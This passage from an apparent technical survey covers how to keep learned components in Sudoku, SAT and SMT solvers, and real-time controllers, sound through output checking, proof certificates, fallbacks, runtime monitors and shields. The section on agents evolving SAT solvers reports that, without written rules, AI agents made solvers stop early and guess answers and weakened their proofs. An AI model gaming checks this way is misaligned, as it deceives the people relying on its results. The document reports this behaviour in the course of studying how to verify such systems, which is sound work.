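G-RRM's network can only change the order in which the solver tries digits. *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner* (Komissarov, 2026) studies Sudoku systems whose network can also delete digits. The main one, CoLT, keeps a list of possible digits for every cell. Its network learns to cross digits off these lists, signal apparent contradictions, and score which cell and digit to guess next.

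Only the last step is exact. Once every cell has a single digit left, a checker tests the grid. The system outputs the grid if it is correct and otherwise outputs nothing. Komissarov compared the checker with a second, independently written one on 25,231 cases, and both gave the same result every time.

Like any output check, this gate keeps wrong grids from getting out but does not make the system complete. On 180 6×6 puzzles with fewer given digits than the training puzzles, CoLT solved 137 and returned nothing for 43. The network's first pass had crossed off a digit that the solution needed in all 43 failures and in none of the successes. Komissarov calls this error *first-pass poisoning*.

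No later step can put a deleted digit back. Starting again doesn't help, because the network makes the same deletions from the same starting grid. CoLT solved 76.1% of the puzzles whether it had 5, 15 or 60 rounds of search. Backtracking and a memory of rejected grids cut the wrong grids it produced from 74,864 to 50, but it still solved exactly the same puzzles. Backtracking can only return to options still on the lists, and here most options were gone before it began.

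One remedy is to run the network on several copies of a puzzle with the digits relabelled, and to delete a digit only if the network deletes it in every copy. With four copies, CoLT solved all 180 puzzles. Requiring agreement across copies makes a fatal deletion less likely but does not rule it out.

When CoLT returns nothing, the user cannot tell whether a solution exists. Komissarov tested it on colouring 40 points with three colours so that no two linked points match. CoLT solved at best 36% of the problems with the fewest links, and none whose points averaged 3.5 links or more. An ordinary backtracking program settles these problems in about a millisecond. Running such a program whenever the network fails, as Kong and colleagues propose for Sudoku, would restore completeness.

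### Consistency and robustness

A designer can also decide in advance how much a bad prediction may worsen the result. In research on algorithms with predictions, *consistency* measures how close an algorithm comes to the best possible result when its predictions are perfect, and *robustness* measures how far from the best it can end up when they are arbitrarily wrong. Both are usually ratios, with the total being minimized divided by the lowest total achievable with full knowledge of the future.

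The standard example is a skier who must decide whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how many days they will ski (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper). Suppose renting costs 1 per day and buying costs 100. A skier who knew the number of days would rent if it were less than 100 and otherwise buy on the first day. Without that knowledge or a prediction, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice the minimum.

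Suppose a network forecasts the length of the season. If the skier trusts it, a correct forecast gives the lowest possible cost. But if it predicts 50 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier rents throughout and pays 1,000 instead of the 100 it would have cost to buy skis. The ratio between these two costs grows without limit as the season gets longer.

Kumar and colleagues' rule hedges using a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The skier buys at the start of day $\lambda b$ if the forecast is at least the purchase price $b$, and otherwise at the start of day $b/\lambda$, if the season lasts that long. With $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, these are days 50 and 200.

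| Forecast | Actual season | Cost under the rule | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 80 days | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

In general, the ratio is at most $1 + \lambda$ if the forecast is perfect and at most $1 + 1/\lambda$ whatever the forecast. Here, the skier gives up a guarantee of 2 for a limit of 1.5 when the network is right and 3 when it is badly wrong. A skier who trusts the network more could set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which gives limits of 1.1 and 11.

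Between these extremes, the limit rises with the size of the error. If the forecast is off by $\eta$ days and the lowest possible cost is $\mathrm{OPT}$, the ratio is at most

$$\min\left\{1 + \frac{1}{\lambda},\; 1 + \lambda + \frac{\eta}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}.$$

If the forecast is off by 20 days and the lowest possible cost is 100, the limit is 1.9. In simulations with seasons of up to 400 days, the rule beat the best methods that don't use predictions on average, even when the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 200 days.

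### A limit that depends on the network

For searches through a tree of possible moves, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proved a limit that depends on how good the network's advice is. The network acts as a *policy*, which gives each possible next move a probability. Multiplying these along a path gives the probability $\pi$ of the whole path. Their method, *Levin tree search*, always explores the position with the lowest $d/\pi$ next, where $d$ is the number of positions on the path to it, including the start. The number of positions $N$ that it explores to find a solution satisfies

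$$N \leq \frac{d}{\pi},$$

where $d$ and $\pi$ now belong to the path to the solution.

To see why, call the solution's score $c$. When the search reaches the solution, every position it has explored scores at most $c$, so each explored branch's length is at most $c$ times its probability. The probabilities of separate branches add up to at most 1, so the lengths add up to at most $c$.

Suppose the solution takes 19 moves, so its path has 20 positions. If the network gives every correct move a probability of 0.9, the path's probability is $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.135, and the search explores at most 148 positions. If the network gives just one of the correct moves a probability of 0.001, the limit rises to about 133,000. If it gives that move a probability of zero, there is no limit, and the search may never find the solution.

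A search that always follows the most probable path can run forever without finding a solution. If one endless branch keeps a probability of 1/2, the search never leaves it to look at a solution with a probability of 1/4. Levin tree search also counts length, so positions further along the endless branch score worse and worse, and the search eventually turns to other branches.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower bound close enough to the upper bound that researchers can train a network directly to reduce the upper bound. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the method with a language model as the policy, which chooses among possible reasoning steps.

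Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network alone solved about 65% of levels in a single attempt. Levin tree search, guided by the network, solved them all, but it explored 6.6 million positions in total, about 3.9 million of them on just two levels. LAMA, an established planner that uses no network, needed 3.2 million for the whole set.

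Putting 99% of the weight on the network's probabilities and spreading the other 1% evenly over the four moves ensures that no move has a probability of zero. This reduced the total to 5 million positions, with less work on the hardest levels and slightly more on the easy ones.

### Running an unguided solver alongside

A stronger safeguard is to mix whole searches, giving equal weight to the network's policy and to one that treats all moves alike. The upper bound on the combined search's work is then at most twice the lower of the two policies' bounds.

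Something similar works for any pair of exact solvers. A program can alternate between a guided and an unguided solver, one step each, and stop when either finishes. If the guided solver alone would take $G$ steps and the unguided one $U$, the program takes at most

$$2\min(G, U)$$

steps. Had Bertram and colleagues' backtracking program alternated in this way after each dead end, no puzzle could have taken more than 384,370 dead ends, twice the unguided maximum, instead of 555,689.

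The two solvers need not get equal shares of the steps. Kumar and colleagues use the same idea to schedule jobs on a computer, with a setting for how much time each method gets. If the guided solver gets 90% of the steps, the program takes at most about 1.11 times as long as the guided solver alone or 10 times as long as the unguided one, whichever is shorter.

Doubling the work can still cause a missed deadline. A problem that takes the unguided solver 3,000 seconds may take the alternating program 6,000, which exceeds the SAT Competition's time limit. Running the two solvers on separate processors avoids most of this delay but uses twice the hardware.

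### Inputs chosen to mislead the network

The ski-rental guarantee holds even if an attacker writes the forecast, since Kumar and colleagues assume nothing about where it comes from or how its errors are distributed. The limit for alternating solvers also holds, because the unguided solver never uses the network's output. However, an attacker who can choose the problem can pick one that is also hard for the unguided solver, and a limit of twice that solver's time is then too long to be useful.

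Levin tree search has the same weakness. Its limit on the number of positions searched holds for every input, but an attacker can look for puzzles in which the network gives the solution a tiny probability, which makes the limit very large. Mixing in a policy that gives every move equal probability caps how far the limit can rise, but with four possible moves at each step, that policy's own limit for a 19-move solution is about 5.5 trillion positions.

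Proving that predictions make exact search faster often requires more assumptions than proving that the harm they do is limited. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) covers problems that ask for a suitable subset of $n$ items. A predictor guesses, for each item, whether it belongs to a particular solution. If at least 60 of 100 guesses are right, a solver only has to test subsets that differ from the prediction in at most 40 places, which is about 2.8% of all subsets. For the same proportion of correct guesses, the saving grows exponentially with the number of items.

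Belova and colleagues prove a speedup of this kind for predictors only slightly better than chance. But they assume that each guess is more likely right than wrong and that an error on one item is independent of an error on any other. An attacker can look for inputs on which the network gets many items wrong together. The solution then lies outside the part that the solver searches, so the solver can find it only by testing the remaining subsets, which eliminates the speedup.

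*Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability* (2025) speeds up SAT solving under a similar assumption, that the solver receives the correct values of a random subset of the variables. An attacker who influences those values can break that assumption too.

The experiments on Sudoku, Sokoban and contest problems did not use inputs chosen to mislead the network, so they give little idea of how often an attacker would succeed. Komissarov's results suggest that misleading some networks could be easy. CoLT's fatal deletions depended largely on which digits appeared in the puzzle, and relabelling the digits often prevented these deletions. An attacker could try different labels until the network deletes a digit that the solution needs. The relabelled puzzle would be no harder for an ordinary solver. This attack would not work on G-RRM, whose network treats all digits alike by design.

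## How can a result be trusted when AI has rewritten the solver?

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote the solver and a learned component guided its choices. Language models can now rewrite the solver itself. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that revised whole SAT solvers, each tens of thousands of lines long, over 70 cycles. Restricted choice no longer protects the answer, because an agent that can edit any line can also edit the code that discards cases. One wrong comparison in that code could make the solver report that a problem has no solution when it has one.

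Output checking still works if the solver returns something to check. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs built for this purpose. A *certifying algorithm* returns every answer with a certificate that the answer is correct. Suppose a program has to divide some people between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. If this is possible, the program returns the division. If not, it returns a ring of an odd number of people, each an enemy of the next. People around the ring would have to alternate between rooms, and because their number is odd, the last would share a room with the first, who is an enemy. Anyone can check either certificate by hand without knowing who or what wrote the program.

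### Proving that a formula has no solution

A checker can verify a SAT solution directly by substituting its values into every clause, much as a person can check a completed Sudoku grid. A claim that no solution exists needs a proof.

Suppose $p$ stands for "Ann works tonight" and $q$ for "Bob works tonight". With $\lor$ for "or" and $\lnot$ for "not", these four clauses contradict each other:

1. $p \lor q$
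2. $p \lor \lnot q$
3. $\lnot p \lor q$
4. $\lnot p \lor \lnot q$

A proof of this has two lines: the new clause $p$ and the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. For each line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and works out what the other clauses then force. If $p$ is false, clause 1 requires Bob to work and clause 2 requires him not to, so $p$ must be true and the checker adds it to the list. For the second line, $p$ is true, so clause 3 requires Bob to work and clause 4 forbids it. The formula therefore has no solution.

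The checker never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. It also catches mistakes, such as a faulty solver giving the same two-line proof for the first three clauses alone. The first line would pass, but the second would fail, because all three clauses are satisfied when Ann and Bob both work.

A checker for *DRAT*, a widely used proof format, does this and also lets the proof delete clauses it no longer needs. Deleting a clause never makes a formula harder to satisfy, so a contradiction among the remaining clauses still proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable. Biere, Faller and colleagues report in *CaDiCaL 2.0* that checking large proofs became practical only once proofs included deletions.

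DRAT also accepts some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. Suppose $p$ means that Ann is on the shift, and no clause in the rota contains its opposite, $\lnot p$. The solver may then add the clause $p$, even if the rota would also work without Ann, because putting her on the shift cannot break a rule. In general, the checker takes one part of the new clause, such as $p$, and finds every existing clause that contains its opposite. It merges the new clause with each of these, leaving out $p$ and $\lnot p$, and tests each result by following forced consequences.

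The main track of the SAT Competition now requires a certificate whether a solver reports a solution or reports that none exists. A separate experimental track is for solvers whose techniques cannot yet produce these certificates. In the main track, a wrong assignment disqualifies the solver, and a problem reported as having no solution counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

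Contests without proofs show what these rules add. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, organises a 2026 contest on a related type of problem. For one part of it, the *PB'26 competition WBO* page says that the organisers verify every solution. When a solver reports that there is no solution, they only check that no other solver found one, and they call the answer "not reliable".

### Proving that nothing better exists

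An optimisation problem needs both kinds of evidence. In the bag example, the best packing was b, c and d, worth 21. Anyone can check that these items fit and that their values add up to 21, but the user also needs a proof that no packing is worth more.

The proof can start from the weight limit, $5a + 7b + 4c + 3d \leq 14$. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives

$$7.5a + 10.5b + 6c + 4.5d \leq 21.$$

Each item can go into the bag at most once, so $a \leq 1$ and $b \leq 1$. Adding half of each of these gives

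$$8a + 11b + 6c + 4.5d \leq 22.$$

The left side is at least the value of the bag, $8a + 11b + 6c + 4d$, so no packing is worth more than 22. This limit is a *dual bound*, and the multipliers 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 are its certificate. The solver can find the multipliers by any method, because the checker only has to multiply and add to verify the bound.

To lower the limit from 22 to 21, the proof splits on item c, as the solver did. Suitable multipliers certify limits of 21.67 without c and 21.86 with it, and both round down to 21. The solver checked seven cases to find this answer, but the proof needs only these two.

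Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy designed the VIPR format in 2017 to record such proofs for mixed-integer programs. Its main steps are the ones used here: adding multiples of inequalities, rounding, and joining two cases that cover every possibility. Another format, VeriPB, works with yes-or-no variables and whole-number coefficients. It can express both optimisation and SAT proofs, and is one of the options in the SAT Competition's *Output Format* rules.

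### Rounding errors

A correct search method can still give a wrong answer if the arithmetic is inexact. Most MIP solvers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, and accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a model contains the constraint $x \leq 1{,}000{,}000\,y$, where $x$ is the number of crates a warehouse ships and $y$ is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. A solver that treats 0.00001 as zero can set $y$ to 0.00001 and count the warehouse as closed, even though the constraint then lets it ship 10 crates.

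Substituting exact values exposes that error, but an error in a bound is harder to notice. If the true bound for a case is 22 and the solver calculates 21.99, it may round down to 21 and discard a case that contains a solution worth 22. Solvers leave a margin for such errors, but they do not usually prove that the margin is wide enough.

One remedy is to do the decisive calculations in exact fractions. SCIP has a mode that does this and can write VIPR proofs, although exact arithmetic takes longer. A solver can also search with floating-point numbers and leave the exact arithmetic to the checker, because slightly wrong multipliers still give a true bound. If the solver had returned 1.499 instead of 1.5 in the bag example, the checker could have made up the difference by adding small multiples of $a \leq 1$, $b \leq 1$ and $c \leq 1$, giving a limit of 22.002 instead of 22.

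The same issue arises in *SMT solvers*, which extend SAT solvers to formulas about numbers, functions and other objects. In Cao, Song and colleagues' *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes formulas intended to certify that a physical system is stable or safe, and SMT solvers check them. One of these solvers may find only that a slightly loosened version of a condition can fail, which leaves open whether the exact condition can fail. LLM2Cert passes such cases to Lean, along with those on which the solvers run out of time. It verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, including 22 that SMT solvers alone had left unresolved.

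### Agents that evolve a solver

Yu and colleagues' system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another edited the code. Each new version had to pass two stages of tests before its speed counted. In the first, it had to compile and run on 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. In the second, it ran on past contest problems with known answers, while separate programs checked its assignments and DRAT proofs. Versions that passed then ran on all 400 problems from the 2024 contest, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes.

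Yu and colleagues then tested the evolved solvers on the problems from the 2025 contest, which had not been used in the process. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The contest's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines, compared with 327 in the official results. Yu and colleagues describe the winner as human-designed, but *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists it among the solvers that people have improved with language models.

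Along the way, 11 versions crashed on some problems, 4 failed the tests of their answers or proofs, and 9 performed significantly worse than before. The pipeline detected these failures and dropped the versions. The four validation failures show most clearly why checking is necessary, because a crash leaves the user without an answer but does not produce a false one.

Written rules also forbade the agents to bypass the checks or end a search based on a prediction. In an early trial of 20 cycles without these rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced significantly slower solvers. Some changes made the solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution, and others weakened its proofs. Yu and colleagues also withheld the contest's scoring formula until after cycle 33 so that the agents would not tailor the solver to the score.

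No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the contest problems. This is good evidence that the programs are correct, but a rare bug could still appear on a new formula. A user who checks the certificate for each new answer does not have to rely on the earlier tests.

A solver still needs checking even when the model may edit only part of it. In AutoModSAT, presented in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites only seven of the solver's functions, which control matters such as when to restart and which variables to prefer. In theory, these decisions are safe and fit within restricted choice. But the functions can also reach the solver's shared data, and one rewritten restart function occasionally deleted learned clauses as well. Deleting learned clauses is harmless if done correctly,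 but the restriction depended on how the model wrote the code.

AutoModSAT therefore checks each finished solver's assignments against the original formula, checks its DRAT proofs with a separate program, drat-trim, and discards any solver that fails. Rewriting can greatly increase the number of problems a solver solves. On 20 problems about assigning a processor's registers, the rewritten solver solved 18, while the version it started from solved an average of 5.8.

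### Solvers written from scratch

An agent can also write a new solver instead of rewriting an existing one. In Janota and Olšák's *LLM2SMT* (2026), Claude Code used an existing SAT solver as a component and wrote the rest of an SMT solver for formulas about equality and unspecified functions. The two researchers wrote none of the code. The resulting solver solved 7,468 standard test problems, compared with 7,500 for z3, a mature solver.

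The first version ignored "and", "or" and "not". A later bug made the solver report that some solvable formulas had no solution. The agent found and fixed many such errors by *fuzzing*, running the solver on large numbers of random formulas and comparing its answers with those of a trusted solver.

Writing proofs was harder. Janota and Olšák asked the agent to make the solver produce a Lean proof whenever it reported that a formula had no solution. The agent had trouble working out which steps the proof needed and which ones Lean's automatic tools could handle, and the researchers once had to write an example proof themselves. Lean accepted 285 of the 4,169 proofs in the main test, or about 7%. More than half of the others failed because one of Lean's tools could not complete a step, and most of the rest ran out of time.

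They found no erroneous proofs, so the failures do not suggest that the answers were wrong. But for the other 93%, the user has to rely on testing and agreement with other solvers. Lean was also an awkward choice for proofs of this size, as Janota and Olšák acknowledge, and formats designed for solvers might have worked better.

AI-written SMT solvers have since become faster than the best hand-written ones on at least one class of problems. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (Janota and Jakubův, 2026) describes primo, a solver for linear arithmetic that outperforms the winner of the 2026 contest for that class. Primo computes with exact fractions, using a fast method for small numbers and a slower one for those that do not fit in 128 bits. The AI agent that wrote it tested it constantly by fuzzing.

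Green and colleagues went further and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas. Writing a solver took about an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. The agent saw 80% of the problems in each family, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest. Many of these solvers identify the kind of problem a formula encodes and then use a method suited to it. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows by counting that there are more rooks than rows to hold them.

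The solver still has to turn this insight into a proof that a checker accepts. With three rooks and two rows, requiring every rook to stand in some row gives three inequalities that add up to at least 3. Allowing at most one rook in each row gives two more that add up to at most 2. VeriPB can express this contradiction directly as a sum of inequalities. A proof that can only derive clauses from existing clauses, without introducing new variables, grows exponentially with the number of rooks.

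Green and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to trust a solver that AI has rewritten, because checking its results is enough. Their agent-written solvers were on average 12 times as fast as the best of four past contest winners on each family, or 5 times as fast including checking time. They were at least 100 times as fast on 27% of the families excluding checking time, and on 14% including it.

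### The cost of a proof

For an ordinary solver, checking a DRAT proof takes roughly as long as finding it, according to Codel and colleagues. The 2025 contest allowed 45,000 seconds for checking, nine times the limit for solving. Some checks of large proofs still ran into problems on machines with 30 gigabytes of memory. Biere and colleagues report that a leading solver lost its place in 2023 because several of its proofs took too long to check.

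Proofs are quicker to check if the solver adds hints. In the LRAT format, each line lists the earlier clauses that lead to the contradiction. The first line of Ann and Bob's proof would list clauses 1 and 2, so the checker would not have to look for them. But hints make the proof longer, and storage is already a problem. CRIL reports that solvers in its 2026 contest generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs, of which 700 gigabytes were useful. CRIL's rules limit each proof to 100 gigabytes and its checking to five hours.

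Solvers that run on many processors at once make this harder, because the processors exchange learned clauses and each one's proof depends on the others'. The SAT Competition's parallel track requires certificates only for solutions. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes how a research group in Karlsruhe also entered a second version of its winning parallel solver that checks its proofs as it runs. This version was much weaker overall, but its answers deserve far more confidence. The group has also developed a format that lets many processors write and check a proof together.

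### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one answer, not the program that produced it. A rewritten solver could return "unknown" for every formula and never fail a check, so completeness still depends on a fallback solver. Checking the output also doesn't reveal what else the program did while it ran. An AI-written solver could delete files and still return a valid proof, which is a reason to run it isolated from the rest of the computer.

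The alternative is to prove that the program itself is correct, as LeanPlan does for its heuristics. Biere and colleagues name only one fully verified competitive SAT solver, IsaSAT. A solver that changes every cycle would need a new proof for each version, while the certificate checker can stay the same for all 70.

That checker must itself be trusted, so modern tools keep the trusted part small by dividing the work. A large, fast program fills in the missing details of the proof. A smaller program, which its developers have proved accepts only valid proofs, then checks the result. An error in the first program can cause a valid proof to fail, but it cannot make the second program accept an invalid one.

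The checker must also receive the right problem. In the SAT Competition, it reads the original formula. In LLM2SMT, the AI-written solver translates the problem into Lean and writes the problem's assumptions as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If the solver mistranslated one of them, Lean could correctly verify a contradiction that the original problem does not contain. Cao and colleagues guard against this by fixing the statement in advance and letting the language model write only the proof. Their system also rejects any proof that adds axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Even then, no proof checker can confirm that the formula expresses the question the user meant to ask.

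## How are learned controllers wrapped when they must act in real time?

A solver's user can wait for a checker to verify a proof and discard the answer if the check fails. But a controller that drives a vehicle must issue commands many times a second, and each one changes the vehicle's speed or position before anyone can judge the result. Engineers faced this problem before they used learned controllers, because some ordinary control software was already too complex to verify.

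One solution is the *Simplex architecture*, in which an advanced controller normally runs the system and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller when necessary. The advanced controller may be a neural network or anything else that nobody can verify. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the design as a safe way to change a control system's software while the system is running. Engineers now use the broader term *runtime assurance* for designs that correct an untrusted controller's commands during operation.

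*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A trusted component lets that program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower, verified program sorts the list instead. This is output checking with a fallback, like Kong and colleagues' proposal for Sudoku.

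Commands to a physical system are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor instead checks the state that the command would lead to, and allows the command if the simple fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state. The states from which the fallback controller can do this form the *recoverable set*.

Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and optimised for many conditions, while its secondary controller uses simpler methods from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

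The fallback can be much less capable than the advanced controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. If a network steers a delivery robot through a crowd, a fallback that can only stop the robot may be enough. But the unverified software must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the monitor, and the fallback must always run on time.

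### When does the fallback have to take over?

A system that currently obeys every safety rule can already be certain to break one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour, too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at $v = 20$ metres per second and can brake at $b = 5$ metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/2b = 40$ metres to stop. If its distance from the wall is $d$, its state is recoverable when

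$$d \geq \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The monitor has to act before the distance falls to 40 metres, because it makes a decision only every $T = 0.1$ seconds and each command stays in force until the next decision. Suppose the learned controller asks to accelerate at $a = 3$ metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds, the vehicle will have travelled about 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, at which speed it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore allow the command only if the distance is at least

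$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}.$$

If the wall is closer, the monitor applies the brakes instead. A monitor that made only one decision per second would need a distance of 74.4 metres, so it would have to intervene much earlier.

A filter that checks only whether the next command would cause a crash before the next decision can intervene too late. If a vehicle were approaching a wall at a steady 20 metres per second, the filter would not intervene until the vehicle was about 2 metres away. Even with full braking from there, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 19.5 metres per second.

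The monitor's guarantee relies on the same kind of argument as branch and bound. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor allows a command only if the next state will also be recoverable. Otherwise, it uses the fallback, which keeps the vehicle in recoverable states. The vehicle therefore always remains recoverable, whatever command the learned controller issues.

This argument also depends on physical facts, unlike the one for branch and bound. If a wet road reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop. If it starts braking 43.2 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7.4 metres per second.

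### Finding the recoverable set

A short formula gives the recoverable set for this vehicle, but systems with many variables rarely have such a formula. One approach Hobbs and colleagues describe is to calculate a set in advance so that the monitor can run quickly. For complex systems this is often impractical, and the calculated set may be much smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary.

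Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback taking over from the state the next command would produce. It allows the command if the simulated system reaches a known safe condition without breaking a rule. A car can end at rest, but an aeroplane must keep flying, for example in a level circle. This approach works better for complex systems, but small errors in the model matter more as the simulation gets longer.

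If the monitor checks plans by simulating them, even the fallback can be a neural network. The monitor only has to ensure that the system always has a plan that passed the check. If the network fails to produce a new plan that passes, the system follows the last one that did until it reaches safety.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a *shield*, an exact program that restricts the agent's actions during training and use.

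One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether the valve is open or closed, 0 to 1 litres flow out each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn when to open the valve so that the heater uses as little energy as possible.

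The shield is built in three steps:

1. A program turns the safety rules into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Here, the states record how recently the valve moved. Breaking a rule leads to an error state.
2. The program combines this automaton with a second one, which describes how the water level can change. The result is a game in which the agent chooses the valve position and the environment chooses any flow within the limits.
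3. The program discards the states from which the environment can force an error, however well the agent plays.

In every remaining state, the agent has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining state. The shield allows exactly these actions. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the program produced the shield in less than a second.

The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, since the level could reach at most 99. A second later, closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could overflow the tank.

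A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions (restricted choice) or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it (a form of output checking). In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield always corrects them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In a simple driving simulation, an agent with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without a shield, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. The only information the shield needed about the car was which sides were within 60 pixels of a wall.

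This assumes that the description of the environment covers everything that can happen. If the water pressure rose and 3 litres per second flowed into the tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow. The method treats any behaviour outside the description as a win for the agent, so the shield is not designed to handle it.

### Control barrier functions

A sudden switch from acceleration to full braking is uncomfortable and can wear out machinery. A *control barrier function* allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function $h$ of the system's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires $dh/dt \geq -\alpha h$ for some positive constant $\alpha$, so $h$ can fall only slowly near the edge and cannot drop below zero. The filter picks the command closest to the learned controller's among those that satisfy this condition. For the vehicle,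 $h = 2bd - v^2$ works, and the condition limits acceleration to at most $\alpha h/(2v) - b$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the vehicle may not speed up when it is 60 metres from the wall. At 50 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 40 metres it must brake fully.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best evidence from real operation comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which supervises human pilots. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

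Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The system is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, which account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. The list of saves cannot confirm this figure because it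 leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

Preventing collisions was the third priority in Auto GCAS's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not activate if the aircraft is too slow, if a subsystem it relies on has failed, or during landing or refuelling. Pilots can also turn it off. These exceptions narrow the protection, but they helped pilots accept the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

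The developers therefore wanted it to act only after an alert pilot would have done so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Control barrier functions have less of a track record on aircraft. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of these functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The backup gets more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set and takes full control at the edge.

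In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 tests over five flights, deliberately trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet in the altitude test, and it never crossed the boundary in the airspace tests, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept its commands within the limits, but the aircraft's controls responded in more complicated ways than its model assumed.

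Singletary and colleagues say that a safety margin or a better model would remove these violations. Fourteen tests are too few to estimate how often the system would fail. The safety argument applies to any source of commands, but all the tests used a human pilot, so they didn't measure how often a neural network would trigger the backup or how well it would fly under such corrections.

### Shields for an uncertain model

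Engineers often have to estimate a model from data. Suppose a robot has crossed an icy patch 100 times without slipping, and a rule allows at most a 1% chance of a slip per crossing. The simplest estimate of that chance is zero, so a shield that relied on it would let the robot cross. But a robot with about a 3% chance of slipping on each crossing would still have a 5% chance of completing 100 crossings without a slip.

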